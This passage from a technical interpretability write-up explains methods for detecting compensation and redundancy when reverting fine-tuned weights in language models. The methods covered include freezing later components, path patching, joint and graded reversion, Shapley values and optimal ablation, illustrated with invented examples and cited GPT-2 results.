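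Random sets of weights test whether a result depends on which weights were chosen. Liao and colleagues' random sets matched VO in number of weights but not in norm, the overall size of the changes (the square root of their summed squares). Drawing more sets wouldn't have helped much, because random sets this large are nearly all alike. On the charts, all ten recovered between 55.4% and 55.6% of the improvement in loss.

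A better method is to pair each chosen weight with a random weight from the same layer that changed by about as much. This matches both the number of weights and the norm of their changes. It doesn't work if the chosen set contains all the largest changes, because no comparable weights are left to draw. Scaling up smaller changes would restore the norm, but the scaled changes would no longer be ones that fine-tuning made.

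These checks detect a saturated score and many duplicates, but not a later component that cancels the same share of a contribution in both the pretrained and the tuned model.

### Freezing later components

To detect that kind of compensation, we can stop the later components from responding. For a reverted component, the procedure is:

1. Run the tuned model on the test prompts and store every component's input and output, along with the scale used in the final normalization.
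2. Give the component its stored input, and compute what its old weights would write.
3. Put that output into the residual stream, keep all later outputs and the scale at their stored values, and calculate the margin.
4. Let normalization, the later MLP layers and the later attention heads recompute, one group after another. Once all of them are free, the result is an ordinary reversion.

Here is an invented example:

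| Free to respond | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| Normalization | 0.9 |
| Normalization and MLP layers | 0.4 |
| Everything | 0.3 |

The component's update contributed 1.0 directly, and the rest of the network compensated for 0.7 of that when the component was reverted. Most of the compensation appeared when the MLP layers were allowed to respond. The share credited to each part of the network can depend on the order in which the parts are allowed to respond, because MLP layers react to changes in attention heads as well as to the reverted component. Trying several orders shows how much the shares change.

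If reverting the update lowers the score a lot when all later components are frozen but only a little when they are free to change, that is good evidence of compensation. It doesn't show whether those components had been opposing the update or took over its function once it was reverted. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the components contributed before the reversion.

The update may still matter if the fall is close to zero with everything frozen, because early layers affect the answer mainly through later ones, which this test holds fixed. The test also misses an update that acts through the same later unit as a duplicate, since that unit is frozen too. If the reverted weights span several layers, the test also leaves out how those layers affect one another, because each component gets its stored input.

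Gong and colleagues removed the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, which copy the right name on the two-name task. This lowered performance by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze those eight heads at their original outputs, performance fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85.

The backups had raised their direct contribution by 1.11, but the further loss is only about half of that, possibly because all the other heads were left unfrozen and could respond to the freezing. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, but this varied so much between sets of prompts that it's a weak control.

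### Path patching

Path patching tests particular routes through the network, between the extremes of freezing everything and freezing nothing. Wang and colleagues used it to measure how one attention head influences another component, the receiver:

1. Store all the outputs from a run on the original prompt and a run on an altered prompt.
2. Run the original prompt again with the head's output taken from the altered one. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would now compute.
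3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value.

The change in the score comes from routes between the head and the receiver that pass through no other head. MLP layers and normalization recompute in step 2, so if an MLP layer erases part of the head's output, that erasure is included in the route's measured effect. Using path patching to measure self-repair therefore requires freezing the MLP layers too.

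Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They treat the network as a formula in which each path gets its own copy of the input. In a network with two layers f₀ and f₁, for example:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. They change it on some paths and keep it on the others. The same approach works for a reversion, because f₀ appears twice and we can use its old weights in either place or both. Let x be 1, let f₀ write 2 with its tuned weights and 1 with its old ones, and let f₁ write −0.5 times whatever it receives:

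| Where f₀ uses its old weights | Output |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.5 |
| Only on the direct path to the output | 0.5 |
| Only on the path through f₁ | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.0 |

An ordinary reversion produces a net loss of 0.5. Path patching splits this into a direct loss of 1.0 and a gain of 0.5, which occurs because f₁ has less to cancel.

The number of paths doubles with every layer of this kind, so a network with 24 such layers has nearly 17 million. Researchers therefore test a short list of paths, and the list may be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such a list for two induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in a transformer with only two layers. Their initial list explained 28% of the heads' effect on the model's loss, and adding more paths raised this to 49%.

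### Joint reversion

Suppose reverting a set of weights A lowers the margin by 0.5 logits, reverting a set B lowers it by 0.6, and reverting both lowers it by 7. If A and B contributed independently, reverting both would lower it by only 1.1. The additional drop of 5.9 logits shows that each set compensates when the other is reverted, since almost all of the function survives as long as either set keeps its tuned values.

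At least two different arrangements produce these numbers:

- In the duplicate case, A and B write the same feature, and a later unit adds about 7 to the margin when it detects both copies and nearly as much when it detects one.
- In the response case, A contributes 6.4 and B contributes 0.6. After we revert A, B contributes 6.5.

| | Duplicate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from reverting A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
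| Loss from reverting B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from reverting both | 7 | 7 |
| Change in B's contribution after reverting A | 0 | +5.9 |
| Loss from reverting A with B's output frozen | 0.5 | 6.4 |

The three reversions can't distinguish compensation from absence, so we have to check whether B's output changes after we revert A. Freezing B is a useful second check, because B's output may change in ways that don't affect the answer. If B is in an earlier layer than A, or both are heads in the same layer, reverting A can't change B's output within one token's computation, so a large joint loss must have another source.

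Joint reversion fails if a third copy exists, because reverting A and B then leaves the function in place. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since a thousand units make almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Removing more also doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's known circuit for the two-name task, which lowered the score by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the score when the circuit is working, but without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the score by 1.08. A small loss from reverting a large set therefore doesn't show that every part of the set is unimportant.

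The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses can also be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this for all 36 pairs of heads they tested, each with one head from an earlier group and one from a later group that depends on information from the earlier one. Once one head in a pair is removed, the other has less effect.

The difference was positive for some backup heads, as in the example. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Another went from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

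### Finding the partner

If A is already under suspicion, there is no need to test every pair. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate, first with A in place and then with A gone, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes about two thousand tests for a thousand candidates. The equivalent for weights is to revert every other region once with A tuned and once with A reverted. In the example, B's effect grows from 0.6 to 6.5.

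Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always find a backup. A completely inactive backup can match an irrelevant component in its output, its effect when removed and the model's sensitivity to small changes in it. The two can then be distinguished only after the main component is removed.

On the two-name task, Gong and colleagues' method, ranking by growth, scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups. The best comparison method that used only the intact model scored 0.67, and the best that used only the damaged model scored 0.77. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalization scales fixed, their method's score rose to 0.98, so rescaling didn't make the backups stand out.

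The method did less well in a broader test. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of head and measured repair directly by freezing each candidate. The growth ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Growth can therefore be used to choose candidates for a joint test, but it can't replace that test. It also doesn't distinguish a response from a duplicate, because B's effect grows by the same amount in both.

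Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, search for redundancy without choosing A in advance. They sort the connections between components into three kinds of gate by comparing what happens when they disrupt a connection in a normal run with what happens when they restore it in a disrupted run:

- If only disrupting it matters, it belongs to an AND gate, which needs all its inputs.
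- If only restoring it matters, it belongs to an OR gate, where one input is enough.
- If both matter, it belongs to an ADDER gate, where the inputs add up.

Most automated searches only disrupt connections, so they can miss some or all of an OR gate's inputs. On the two-name task, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different ones. Searches that used both tests also produced more similar sets of connections across runs, perhaps because they no longer selected just one of several interchangeable inputs.

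The gates were tested by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but this is partly a result of how those connections were selected. The ADDER result is more informative, because removing two connections did much more damage than removing one.

For weights, reverting corresponds to disrupting, and grafting to restoring. The classification then depends on the score and the cut-off. In Liao and colleagues' charts, the VO changes look like an input to an OR gate when the score is accuracy, but more like an input to an ADDER when the score is margin, where reverting and grafting give much closer results. Chen and colleagues have a similar problem, because ADDER connections can end up in the wrong category when one of their two lists of connections is longer than the other. They measured this mismatch for lists of different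 lengths and found it acceptable when the two were about equally long, so they keep the lengths about equal.

### Graded reversion

All of these tests revert a set of weights completely. We can also revert it in steps:

weights at step α = θ₁ − α × (γ ⊙ Δ)

At α = 0 the model is fully tuned, and at α = 1 it has lost all the chosen changes. The margin may follow several patterns in between:

- It falls in a steady line if the contribution simply shrinks, or if later components compensate for a fixed share.
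- It falls and then levels off or recovers if a backup switches on once the signal is weak enough.
- It hardly moves if a duplicate supplies the same later unit. If we revert both copies together, it may hold for several steps and then drop sharply.

A shallow line could come from an update that contributes 0.3 to the margin or from one that contributes 1.0 with 70% compensation. Repeating each step with all later components frozen distinguishes the two, because the margin then falls by 0.3 in the first case and by 1.0 in the second. Measuring each later component's contribution at every step shows which ones respond and whether they respond gradually.

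However, equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps in the output, because what a head copies depends on the product of its value and output weights. Suppose fine-tuning moved one of these from 1 to 2 and the other from 1 to 3, so that the product went from 1 to 6. Halfway back, the weights are 1.5 and 2 and the product is 3, but the midpoint between 1 and 6 is 3.5. A later component that responds in exact proportion to the head's output would therefore trace a curve against α, and a sharp enough curve could look like a threshold. It's safer to plot the response against the actual change in the reverted component's output.

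Alternatively, we can leave the weights unchanged and blend the outputs from the old and new weights on the same stored input. This gives equal steps, like the doses that Ahmad and colleagues used on activations, though the blended outputs may not match what any real set of weights would produce. As in their experiments, we can trust a straight-line fit more if it also predicts steps that weren't used to fit it. Looking at prompts one at a time also helps, because an average can hide thresholds.

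Gong and colleagues found coarser evidence of a graded response. As they removed one, two and then three name movers, the known backups became steadily more active, while similar random heads did not. This shows that the response grows with the damage, but three steps are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, can be used to divide the 7 logits from a joint reversion between A and B. It gives each set the average of what that set adds over every order in which the sets could go back into the model.

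With two sets there are only two orders. Adding A to a model with neither set raises the margin by 6.4, and adding it to a model that already has B raises it by 0.5. A's value is therefore:

(6.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 3.45

With only two sets, the Shapley value is the average of the gain from grafting a set and the loss from reverting it. B's value is (6.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 3.55, and the two sets' values add up to 7. Sharing the credit this way avoids the conclusion that neither set matters. But the values are the same whether B duplicates A or responds to its absence, so we can't use them to detect compensation.

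Shapley values can also mislead when old and new weights work badly together. In the example where an early layer's weight changes from 1 to −2, a later layer's changes from 1 to −1, and the output is their product, fine-tuning raises the output from 1 to 2. Updating the early layer lowers the output by 3 if the later layer has its old weight and raises it by 3 if the later layer has its new one, so the early layer's Shapley value is 0. The later layer gets credit for the whole improvement of 1, even though its new weight helps only with the early layer's new weight.

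An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of sets, which means testing 32 models for five sets, 1,024 for ten and almost 17 million for 24. Researchers can instead sample random orders of the sets. With 24 sets, a thousand orders take around 23,000 tests. If the amount a set adds typically varies by 1 logit between orders, the estimate will have a standard error of about 0.03 logits. Gong and colleagues mention an earlier method, Neuron Shapley, that averages over many combinations this way. Their own method fixes one combination because they want to know what happens after a particular failure.

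### Optimal ablation

Some of the damage in a removal test comes from what replaces the component, not from its loss. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of the component's information about the input "deletion" and the harm done by the replacement "spoofing". The replacement may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that did not occur in training.

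Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with a constant vector a*, the one that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of loss(model with output a, original model)

A constant carries no information about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. Choosing the best constant keeps spoofing low. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than the best constant's.

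Finding the vector takes some training, but the model's weights stay fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with mean, resample and zero ablation on GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLP blocks, using the two-name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured with the other three methods therefore came from the values they substituted for the component's output.

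Reversion already provides a natural replacement, the output of the old weights. This output depends on the prompt, so Li and Janson's guarantee doesn't cover it, but the best constant is still a useful comparison. If reverting a component does more damage than replacing its output with the constant, lost information can't be the whole explanation, because the constant contains no information about the prompt. Some of the old weights' output must be disrupting the later layers.

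Optimal ablation still allows compensation. The later layers can respond to the constant as to any other replacement, and the search favours a constant with which they perform well. A small loss shows that the model can perform well without the component's varying output, but the component may still have contributed a lot before it was ablated. Like the mean, the best constant can also preserve a behaviour that is the same on every prompt, so this method is a poor test of fine-tuning that adds such a behaviour.

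### Unusual activations

Freezing and joint removal may push the model further from its normal activations than an ordinary reversion does, so a loss might come from the unusual state rather than the missing function.

The objection matters little when every later component is frozen, because none of them recomputes and so none can malfunction. The test only changes one term in a sum. The objection is more serious for partial freezing, where an unfrozen component receives a mixture of stored and altered outputs. Gupta and colleagues saw a loss of about twice what they had removed when they froze a group of later heads, and such a mixture may be part of the reason. Joint reversion has the same problem because it combines more old weights with tuned weights that never trained with them.

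Tests that tell compensation from absence are often unnecessary. Rushing and Nanda found that repair is usually incomplete, so removing a repaired head still changes the logit noticeably. With 70% repair, removing a contribution of 3 logits still causes a loss of 0.9. An ordinary reversion scored by margin should therefore find most of the large contributors, without putting the model in a stranger state than necessary.

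This reply holds on average but not for every component. With the same 70% repair, a contribution of 0.2 shows up as only 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Rushing and Nanda suspect that the loss of some heads with a sizeable direct effect is almost fully repaired, and the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested made up for more than the whole loss. Incomplete repair also doesn't help detect duplicates, because each can completely mask the effect of ablating the other without any component responding.

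It makes sense to start with ordinary reversions and use freezing and joint reversion only on sets of weight changes that seem to have no effect. A matched control can then help check whether the effect of a joint reversion is just general disruption. If reverting A and B together lowers the logit by 7, but reverting A and adding random changes that match B in number and size lowers it by about 1, general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference.
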